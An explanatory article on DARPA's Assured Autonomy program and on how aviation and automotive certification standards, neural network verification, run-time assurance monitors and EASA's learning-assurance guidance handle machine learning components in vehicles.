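# DARPA's Assured Autonomy program and certification standards for machine learning in aircraft and cars

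## How safety certification works and what DARPA set out to add

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. It studied the safety of aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles that contain neural networks. A neural network is a computer model with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by fitting the model to examples. A part of a vehicle that gets its behavior from training data is called a learning-enabled component. Such components do well at tasks for which nobody can write adequate rules, such as finding an obstacle in a camera image, but they fit badly into the methods engineers and authorities have used for decades to judge safety-critical software.

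### Conventional certification

Before an airliner can carry passengers, it needs approval from an authority such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. The work begins with a hazard assessment, in which engineers consider what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed and assign a design assurance level (DAL) based on the effect. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, and level E where it would have no effect on safety. A flight control computer is usually level A, and the cabin entertainment system is usually level E.

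The level fixes how much work the developers must do and document. DO-178C governs software and consists largely of objectives to meet. Developers write high-level requirements (what the software must do), refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from directly, and then write the code. They must record a link from every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and from every piece of code back to a requirement, since code without one performs a function that nobody specified.

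Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised, a step called structural coverage analysis. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule that allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle, three tests satisfy MC/DC: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. Coverage analysis does not prove the code correct, but it does check the tests and the requirements, because a line that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a surplus function.

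The automotive counterpart is ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and here D is the strictest. As in aviation, a higher level calls for more rigor in requirements, design and testing.

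### Why a neural network does not fit

Suppose a network has to recognize runway signs. The requirement is easy to write, but no single weight implements it, and an engineer who inspects a weight cannot tell which requirement it serves. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) locates the gap in the certification process at the mapping from requirements to lines of code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a network's real source code is its training process and its weights, and that the requirements document specifies neither. A network whose weights stay fixed after training will normally return the same output for the same input, so the 2026 paper goes too far when it also calls a network's output non-deterministic. Engineers still lack a reason to expect the right output for inputs that nobody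 has tried.

One way around the problem is to treat the trained model itself as the low-level requirements. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) checks this approach against the 43 verification objectives of DO-178C. The code then traces easily to the model, because it only has to compute what the model prescribes. But reviewers now have to confirm that the model is accurate, consistent and traceable to the high-level requirements, and they cannot do that by reading a model they do not understand. Nobody can show how much of the model's content the tests have covered, either.

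Structural coverage has the opposite problem because it is too easy to achieve. The program that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, with few branches, so processing a single image can execute nearly every line. The 2022 analysis concludes that developers can achieve the coverage objectives, but the result is generally not representative. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which worked out the objectives for a level C system, omitted structural coverage for that reason.

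Instead of counting lines of code, researchers have tried measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its small computing units) that the tests activate. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), 25 random inputs are enough to bring neuron coverage close to 100 percent, yet the network can still behave wrongly in unusual cases. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) modeled more demanding criteria on MC/DC. Even under these criteria, neurons lack the link to requirements that makes coverage meaningful in ordinary software, so an engineer can learn little from an unexercised neuron about what is missing.

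### Why testing alone is not enough

If nobody can inspect the inside of a component, the obvious alternative is to run it for a long time and count failures. The arithmetic is discouraging. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial, and let the trials be independent. A system then passes n trials without failure with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence accepts at most a 5 percent chance that a system this bad would pass, and so sets

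(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so the tester needs roughly 3/p trials without a failure.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the policy research institute RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

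DARPA used a much larger number from the same report. In *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing that presented the plan to prospective contractors, program manager Sandeep Neema cited 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Kalra and Paddock had calculated the 11 billion miles for the harder task of demonstrating an improvement over human drivers. They assumed that autonomous cars really are 20 percent safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and calculated how far a fleet must drive to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95 percent confidence. The required distance grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates, and would be 215 billion miles if the cars were only 5 percent safer. The slide does not explain any of this, so a reader could easily mistake 11 billion miles for the minimum.

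Actual driving has since come close to the smaller figure of 275 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. This is strong evidence on injuries, which are common enough to count. It does not satisfy the zero-failure rule for deaths, which applies only if no deaths occurred and the system and conditions stayed the same throughout. Waymo's headline comparison also combines deaths with serious injuries. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Most importantly, the cars drove these miles after entering service. Waymo treats the miles as a retrospective check and judges readiness by a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim of safety to evidence.

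Aircraft would need even more testing. Rules for large airliners allow a catastrophic failure condition no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating that through testing would take three billion failure-free hours. This is why aviation has never relied on testing alone for software, and why the loss of traceability and meaningful coverage matters so much.

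### The Assured Autonomy program

When DARPA (2017) announced the program on August 16, 2017, Neema named two assumptions behind existing standards that no longer held. The standards had been written mainly for systems with a human in the loop, and on the assumption that a system stops learning once it is deployed. DARPA proposed "continual assurance", which its program page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines as assurance given provisionally at design time, then monitored, updated and evaluated in operation.

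Neema's briefing divided the work into four technical areas:

- Design for assurance: tools to design, formally verify and simulate systems with learning-enabled components.
- Assurance monitoring and control: safer learning algorithms, and monitors that enforce safety limits or detect that conditions have drifted away from the training data.
- Dynamic assurance: assurance cases that software can re-evaluate while the vehicle operates.
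- Integration and experimentation: test vehicles, simulators and challenge problems for the other teams.

The first three are connected by conditional evidence, DARPA's term for evidence that holds only while stated assumptions hold. For example, a proof might show that an aircraft stays within two meters of the taxiway centerline as long as the camera's position error remains below half a meter. The proof is sound at design time, but nobody can promise that the camera will always be that accurate. The design team therefore passes the assumption to the monitoring team, which builds a check for it. If the check fails in operation, the proof no longer supports the safety claim, and the dynamic assurance case must reflect this so that the vehicle can slow down or stop. By contrast, the evidence in a conventional assurance case is settled before the vehicle enters service.

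The scheme's weak point is that someone must be able to state the assumption in a form that a monitor can measure. Position error against a surveyed line is measurable, at least in tests, but it is far harder to define a measure of whether the scene resembles the training images.

DARPA planned three phases over 48 months, from May 2018 to April 2022. Three organizations supplied the vehicles for the first phase, and DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes what the teams did with them. Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT on a small test aircraft that taxied by itself. In a live exercise, the monitoring software detected an obstacle and routed the aircraft around it. When the testers added noise to the camera feed or obscured it, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. HRL Laboratories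 and an Army vehicle research center used a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, to test a verified method for separating ground from obstacles in laser scans. Northrop Grumman, Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania had an underwater vehicle inspect seafloor infrastructure without a prior map.

These were demonstrations, and DARPA's account includes no failure rates. The underwater result mostly shows savings in time and energy on a mission, which are useful but provide little evidence about assurance. Neema said at the time that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment.

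Other contractors included the software company Galois, which led a group with Purdue, the University of Texas at Austin, Oregon State and Rice. Galois' *Assured Learning* lists aims including provably correct training, automated testing and recovery from errors during operation.

### Targets and results

The 2017 briefing contained a table of targets, which Neema marked as illustrative. Bidders were to propose their own metrics along the same lines.

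| Objective | Situation in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that design tools can handle | 10+ dimensions, no learning-enabled components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 components |
| Monitoring overhead | none stated | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in a dynamic assurance case | none stated | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
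| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | one tenth | one hundredth | one thousandth |

A dimension here is a quantity that describes the system's state, such as speed or heading, and overhead is the extra load on the vehicle's computing resources. The goal in the last row is the most ambitious. A thousandth of the 2017 figure is 10 to 100 trials, and by the 3/p rule even 100 trials without failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. Nearly all of the remaining confidence would have to come from proofs, simulation and monitoring.

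No public result appears to address any of the program's four targets. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the call for proposals for another program, gives the fullest official account of the outcome. It credits Assured Autonomy with verification tools that explore a system's behavior comprehensively, with monitors and recovery strategies, and with a framework for assurance cases, but gives no figures for scale, overhead or trials saved. It also describes problems that remained. Engineers could find defects in a network faster, but could only try to fix them by retraining, which might not work. And a monitor that often switches to a fallback keeps the vehicle safe but compromises the mission.

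Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella reached a similar judgment from outside the program in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). They credit the program with advances in formal methods and run-time monitoring, and say the remaining gaps will stay unclear until engineers work out where such methods fit in the ordinary development process.

The end of the program is poorly documented. By May 2022, DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's operational test office, listed William Martin as project lead. DARPA still called the program ongoing that June, after the planned 48 months. HRL's contract, worth up to $12.6 million, had a term of six years and four months from May 2018, according to the contract database HigherGov. The public did receive a collection of tools, which DARPA lists on a portal.

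There are three competing views of what evidence should be sufficient for certification. The first is that the vehicle's behavior must be guaranteed, either by a mathematical proof about the network or by a trusted monitor that takes over before the vehicle crosses a safety limit. The second is that developers should follow a disciplined process, in the tradition of DO-178C, that also covers training data and the training process. The third is that developers should make a reasoned case for the whole vehicle, using proofs, tests and process records as evidence for an explicit claim. Assured Autonomy worked on the guarantees and the reasoned case. In 2017, DARPA presented its goal-oriented approach as an alternative to process-oriented standards.

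## Proving or bounding what a neural network does

If safety depends on guaranteed behavior, a certification authority needs to know what the network, or the vehicle containing it, will do, but not how the network was trained.

### Neural network verification

Neural network verification is a mathematical proof that a trained network's outputs satisfy a property for every input in a defined set. Such proofs are possible because a network with fixed weights is just a long formula. In the networks that suit verification best, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1:

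h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

Suppose that safety requires y to be at least 0. Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, carry the range of each quantity through the formula. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and so does h1. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. This gives y a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2, which does not settle whether y can fall below 0. The lower bound comes from combining h1 = 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0, with h2 = 1, which happens only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.

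Splitting the inputs into two cases removes the impossible pairing. If x1 is at least x2, then h2 = x1 − x2, and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which cannot be negative. If x1 is below x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which cannot be negative either. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Only h2 needed splitting here, because x1 + x2 is never negative. Each unit whose sum could have either sign can double the number of cases. Thirty such units give up to 2^30 cases, about a billion, and 300 give up to 2^300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools use bounds to discard most cases without examining them, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of such units.

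A proof about an aircraft must also cover more than a single network output, because the aircraft's path depends on a long series of outputs. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, combined bounds on a network's advice with bounds on how the aircraft can move, and computed every way an encounter could unfold. Under those assumptions, they proved that small networks for horizontal or vertical avoidance were safe. When they loosened the bounds on the aircraft's movement, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

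### TaxiNet

Networks that take in camera images are much harder to verify. For Assured Autonomy, Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Its network uses an image from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline and how many degrees its heading is off. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering command. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centerline.

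In the small example, the input set was every pair of numbers between 0 and 1. For TaxiNet, it would be every runway image the camera might capture, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values look like a runway. Researchers have mostly settled for proving that adding a limited amount of noise to a given image cannot change the output much. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that this leaves out changes such as different lighting or skid marks.

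In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures instead of a proof. They described the aircraft's starting position, the weather and the time of day in a scenario language. A toolkit called VerifAI drew test cases from that description and ran each one in a flight simulator for 30 seconds. Because the aircraft started up to 8 m from the centerline and up to 30 degrees off course, the team relaxed the requirement so that the aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centerline in 10 seconds and then stay there.

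In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met even this relaxed requirement only 55 percent of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 percent of runs. When the team replaced the network's estimates with the true values, all the failed cases succeeded, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller. Dim morning light caused some failures. Others clustered where a second runway crossed the first and obscured its markings. Performance was also erratic on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image, but it steadied when the team turned off shadows in the simulator.

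The team then retrained the network several times, keeping the size of the training set the same:

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the relaxed requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| New images covering varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| The same, with conditions sampled more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

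The last version handled the intersection better but did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the team trained the version that had scored 82 percent further with added intersection images, and its score fell to 73 percent. DARPA later described the same difficulty with retraining. Fremont and colleagues call a 14 percent failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and stress that TaxiNet was a prototype. The tests also used deliberately difficult starting positions, so the percentages do not predict how often the system would fail in ordinary taxiing.

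Katz and colleagues obtained a proof for a small network that performs the same taxiing task, with funding from NASA and the National Science Foundation rather than DARPA. To avoid having to define "every runway image," they trained a second network, a generator, to draw runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two values that account for other variation, such as which part of a centerline dash is in view. Feeding the generator's images straight into the taxiing network gives a combined network with four inputs, whose ranges are easy to state, instead of 128 pixels.

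The team divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool found the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network could command. The team then calculated every cell the aircraft might reach in the next time step at a taxi speed of 5 m/s, rounding outward so that it missed none. The analysis proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway from almost any position if its heading error was reasonably small. It was inconclusive for cells near the edge with the nose pointing outward. It also showed that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees would settle near the center within 16 seconds.

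These results hold only for images the generator can produce. The team trained it on 10,000 simulated images of one 200-meter stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day for later work. The proof may therefore not cover the shadows and dim mornings that made TaxiNet fail. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the team had also shrunk the images from 200 × 360 pixels in color to 8 × 16 in gray to make the problem tractable. In DARPA's terms, the result is conditional evidence. It depends on the camera seeing only images the generator can produce, which is hard to check in operation.

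### What verification can handle now

Complete proofs are still practical only for a narrow range of problems. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, review the methods for collision avoidance and find none that is both scalable and complete, meaning able to settle every case. Their own solution relies on an existing table of the right answers for this task, which needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB.

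One method trains a network to imitate a lookup table, compares the two at every entry, and stores the entries the network gets wrong in a small correction table. In operation, the computer checks the correction table first, then the network. Networks with three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 units each reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries, and the correction table supplied the rest. The combined system therefore matches the original table at every grid point, but it isn't guaranteed to be right between points. The tests used simplified systems, and the full tables are up to 10,000 times larger. The method also requires a complete table to check against, which no one could build for runway images.

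Darren Cofer of the avionics company Collins Aerospace made much the same distinction in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). He judged that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify even for design assurance level A, but that complex networks, such as those for vision, could not yet meet the objectives.

### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor watches the network and switches to a trusted backup before the vehicle crosses a safety limit, so no proof about the network is required. The standards organization ASTM International sets out this architecture in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (current edition 2021).

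The standard's first example, automatic ground collision avoidance, contains no neural network. The untrusted function is the pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness. An input manager checks the sensor data, which the safety monitor uses to determine whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If it is, the monitor commands the switch to hand control to the backup, an autopilot that flies a recovery maneuver. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain.

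The US Air Force has fitted such a system to its F-16 fighters, and Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* credits it with saving nine lives. That is good evidence for the architecture, but not for its use around a neural network, because the system uses no machine learning, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). The system steps in only after a human pilot would have acted, so it rarely interferes with a mission.

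The designer has to choose a bound that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside that bound at which the backup takes over. The gap between them must leave enough room to detect the problem, switch to the backup and complete the recovery.

Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, pointing 10 degrees away from the centerline, and must never be more than 8 m from it. It drifts sideways at 5 × sin 10°, or about 0.87 m/s. If detection and switching take 1 second, the aircraft drifts another 0.87 m before the backup acts. If the backup then needs 2 m to stop the drift, the switch must come by

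8 − 2 − 0.87 ≈ 5.1 m.

If the position measurement can be wrong by 1 m, the threshold moves in to 4.1 m. At 30 degrees off course the drift is 2.5 m/s, so the threshold is 3.5 m even if the recovery distance does not grow. A fixed threshold must allow for the worst heading, so it will often trigger unnecessarily. ASTM permits thresholds that change with the situation, but recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate and protection against rapid switching.

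The guard works only in conditions where a monitor can detect trouble and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. The standard calls these conditions the system's coverage and forbids using the system outside them. The guard must also be as trustworthy as the network's function requires. *ASTM F3269*, an account by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, explains that if the function calls for level A, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet level A.

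### Where the standard came from

The first edition of F3269 appeared in October 2017, seven months before work on Assured Autonomy began, so the standard cannot have come from the program. Hook and Skoog trace it to NASA's work on ground collision avoidance and say that ASTM formed its working group to capture an architecture NASA had developed. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the general idea further back, to a 2013 Air Force study and the 1998 "simplex architecture", in which a simple, reliable controller protects a high-performance one.

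The 2021 edition added guidance on coverage and on using several monitors, along with more examples, including an autopilot that uses machine learning. Nagarajan and colleagues credit the work on multiple monitors to research by NASA and for the Air Force. The chair of the revision group worked at Boeing, which also supplied a test aircraft to Assured Autonomy, but that does not show that the program shaped the text. Collins built its guard for TaxiNet on the 2017 edition, so that edition did influence the program.

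### The Collins demonstrations

Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents Collins's first guard, which made three estimates of the aircraft's distance from the centerline without relying on the network. It used GPS for one, conventional image processing that looks for the painted line for another, and inertial sensors that measure acceleration for the third. A selector picked the estimate with the highest confidence, and another component then allowed normal speed, slowed the aircraft or stopped it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

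To test the guard, the team used badly trained networks. One had been trained only on morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The team also used formal specifications to generate the selector and the component that issued the speed commands, along with proofs of their correctness. Unlike the network, these parts are small enough for such proofs. The demonstration shows that the guard can catch a gross defect, but the slides do not give how often it missed one or stopped the aircraft needlessly.

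The next task was avoiding other aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a Boeing network that learned by trial and error in a simple simulation to plan a route around another aircraft. The network succeeded in 98 percent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters, but Osipychev and his colleagues concluded that it needed a safety layer on top. Results from a verification tool called Marabou supported that conclusion. According to Cofer, the tool found cases in which the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

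The network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route. Collins supplied the safety layer, which predicted where both aircraft would go and chose a plan that kept them far enough apart. Boeing demonstrated its network on a Cessna 208 in Washington State in 2021. Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* reports a flight demonstration with run-time assurance around a collision-avoidance network, but gives no figures for encounters or interventions. The arrangement has worked in flight, but these demonstrations don't establish how often it fails.

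Companies and researchers have extended the approach. Shield AI (2025), a defense company, says it first flew a ground-collision guard with multiple monitors on a Cessna 170 in June 2025. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applied control barrier functions to the VISTA F-16, a test jet. These functions define which commands keep an aircraft inside a safe region, so a guard can slightly adjust an unsafe command instead of replacing the controller.

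### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check the network's inputs. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* presents Vanderbilt University's method, conformal anomaly detection, which the group evaluated on airport images, driving data and an underwater vehicle. In one version, a separate network learns to compress and reconstruct normal images. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error can be used to measure how unusual an image is.

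The method then compares each new image's score with the scores of normal images set aside for calibration. Suppose there are 999 calibration images and 4 score at least as high as the new one. Counting the new image, 5 of the 1,000 images score that high, so its p-value is 0.005. An alarm set at 0.01 will go off for about 1 percent of normal images, provided they resemble the calibration set. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm every ten seconds on average, which is a good reason to combine evidence from several images before acting.

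Checking whether an image is familiar to a network does not establish whether the network's answer is right. Collins used this kind of check in its taxiing guard only to decide when the aircraft could resume after slowing or stopping, and based the decision to intervene on measured position.

### Can the guard be simpler than the network?

Cofer raised the main difficulty in the 2020 slides: the monitor and the backup may be as hard to verify as the network. Runway position is easier to monitor because GPS can measure it independently. But if the network's job is to detect unexpected obstacles, the monitor must detect them too, and a second camera network would be as hard to verify as the first. The monitor could instead use a different sensor and be less precise, since it only has to detect that something is ahead, not identify it. This works for large obstacles that radar or laser scanning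 can detect reliably, but not for reading signs, for which there may be no simpler measurement.

The usual reason for using a network in an aircraft that already has a trustworthy backup is that the network can be faster, more accurate or more efficient, while the backup only has to be safe. But the backup still needs a safe option. A taxiing aircraft can stop, though stopping on an active runway can be dangerous, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. In most of the 2 percent of encounters that Boeing's network failed, the aircraft had started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable, even if a backup had taken over at that point.

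Defenders reply that designers should use the coverage rule to exclude such situations, by having the aircraft act earlier or by restricting where it may operate. This preserves the guarantee but limits what the aircraft can do. It also relies on other traffic behaving as assumed. Boeing's network was trained for a single intruder with a steady course and a perfectly known position.

The quality of the network matters even with a good guard. If the network brings the aircraft to the trigger threshold once in 100 hours, and the guard fails in one of every 10,000 such events, the aircraft crosses its safety limit about once in a million hours. If the network reaches the threshold a hundred times less often, the aircraft crosses the limit about once in 100 million hours, as long as the guard is equally reliable in the rarer events. ASTM accordingly advises designers not to use run-time assurance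 to make up for a poorly designed function. This advice leaves open how much evidence about the network a regulator should still demand.

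## Approving a trained network for aircraft

Even with a proof or a guard, an authority must decide what evidence to require about the network itself. EASA focuses on how the developers built it, in the tradition of DO-178C, while the FAA prefers to evaluate the finished model.

EASA's approach, learning assurance, consists of planned actions that give confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle inputs it has not seen before. EASA gives the details in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The concept papers are not binding, but companies can learn from them what future rules are likely to require.

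### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and tests of larger and larger parts of the system go up the right. EASA joins two Vs into a W. The first covers data and training and ends with a verified model. The second covers converting that model into a form an aircraft computer can run and testing it on that computer.

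Suppose a company wants a network to find the runway in camera images during landing. The company first defines the requirements and the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is designed to work. These include the weather, the time of day, and camera properties such as brightness and blur from vibration. The company will check its data and tests against these conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, states that developers get no further guidance on how to define the domain, and proposes a table format for it.

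The team then collects and labels images and divides them into three sets. It uses the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare candidate models, and the test set for the final check. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no images with the other two and ideally comes from real flights.

Developers can check that the data are complete by dividing the domain into cells and counting the images in each. Six conditions, each split into ten ranges, give a million cells, and many will be empty. EASA also expects developers to evaluate performance across every pair of conditions. Six conditions form 15 pairs with 100 combinations each, which leaves only 1,500 combinations to cover. A fault that appears only when three conditions coincide could still go undetected.

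During training, the team records its choices and results and shows that it can reproduce the process. It then runs the model on the test set and checks how it responds to sensor noise, snow, fog, and images from outside the domain. If the results are poor and the team changes the data or the training, it may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. Repeated retraining like TaxiNet's could therefore become expensive.

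In the second V, engineers freeze the weights and convert the model for the aircraft's computer, perhaps with less precise arithmetic. Existing software and hardware guidance covers most of this work, although EASA expects graphics processors to need their own guidance. The engineers run the same test set on the converted model and explain any differences. Finally, they test the model on the target hardware, connected to the real sensors.

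### Generalization bounds

One of the objectives requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning a limit on how far the model's error rate in operation can differ from its error rate in development. If E_in is the error on the training data and E_out the expected error in operation, the developer has to show that

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for example, there is a better than 95 percent chance that the two error rates differ by less than one percentage point.

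Statistical learning theory provides a formula for ε:

ε = √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of examples that the family can sort into two groups in every possible way. For d = 1,000 and N = 100,000, ε is about 0.23, so the bound allows a model with a 1 percent error rate in training to have an error rate of up to 24 percent in operation. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 124 million examples, and d is usually far higher than 1,000 for vision networks. EASA concedes that for large models such bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data.

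A developer can instead derive a bound from a separate test set, and this bound doesn't depend on the model's flexibility. With 100,000 independent test images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is less than 0.4 percentage points above the measured one. This is much better, but the images must be independent, and frames from the same landing are not. Both methods also assume that the data represent the images the camera will capture in service. A dirty lens or an unusual airport can break that assumption, so the bound is conditional evidence in DARPA's sense.

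EASA managed a two-year study, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find workable methods for learning assurance. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out with European Union funding, according to EASA. Issue 02 adopts the study's finding that developers must assess the completeness of data case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert judgment. On generalization bounds, Issue 02 names no method from MLEAP and says only that the project's results should help to refine the means of compliance. It therefore gave developers of large networks no settled way to meet its objective on these bounds through theory.

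### From guidance to rules

EASA has broadened its guidance in stages and begun to turn it into rules. Its September 2026 summary for aviation authorities gives most of the dates of these steps (EASA, 2026).

| Document | Date | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 01 | December 2021 | AI that assists a person (Level 1) | Updated by Issue 02 |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Adds AI that works with a person and can act under full human oversight (Level 2) | Published guidance, not binding |
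| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (Level 3) | Comments closed August 12, 2026; still "proposed" in September |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed rule; the three-month consultation has ended |

Boeing trained its collision-avoidance network by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Issue 02 leaves reinforcement learning for later, so Proposed Issue 03 is the first of these papers to address a network trained this way. EASA (2026) calls Proposed Issue 03 the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. At Level 3, the person responsible may be in a remote location or not involved at all.

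NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, is a general framework that responds to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would apply the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation in 2026. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described EASA as still moving toward such requirements, and EASA's list of recent work that month included only the first proposal. In the meantime, EASA handles each application through special conditions written for that project.

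### The draft industry standard

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for technical detail, as they do with DO-178C. A joint committee of two standards organizations, SAE International (group G-34) and the European body EUROCAE (group WG-114), is drafting the standard for machine learning, designated ARP6983 and ED-324.

The draft centers on the machine learning constituent, which is one or more trained models and their data processing, assured as a single unit. Including the data processing makes sense because a mistake in resizing an image can be as harmful as a badly trained weight. Existing standards still apply to the aircraft system above the constituent and to the ordinary software and hardware below it.

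According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, the first edition of the standard covers only offline supervised learning. Developers train the model on labeled examples and fix its weights before it enters service. If the model kept learning in service, the aircraft would soon be flying with a different model from the one the authority approved. The standard leaves reinforcement learning for a second edition.

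Developers also cannot use the draft for anything more critical than DAL C. EASA's Issue 02 sets the same limit for aircraft, and a lower limit, level D, for models trained without labels. For air traffic management, the draft allows software one assurance level higher than EASA does.

The zero-failure rule, which requires about 3/p trials without a failure to show a failure rate of p, helps explain why the higher levels are harder. Level C normally corresponds to failures that regulators allow about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing that rate by testing takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or one year for 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. For a catastrophic failure, at one in a billion hours, the same fleet would need 10,000 years.

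These limits apply to failures of aircraft functions. A DAL is not a failure rate for software, and safety assessments conventionally assign software no failure probability. Machine learning weakens that convention because, where the safety assessment is quantitative, EASA wants developers to use the model's performance figures to estimate conservatively how often it will fail.

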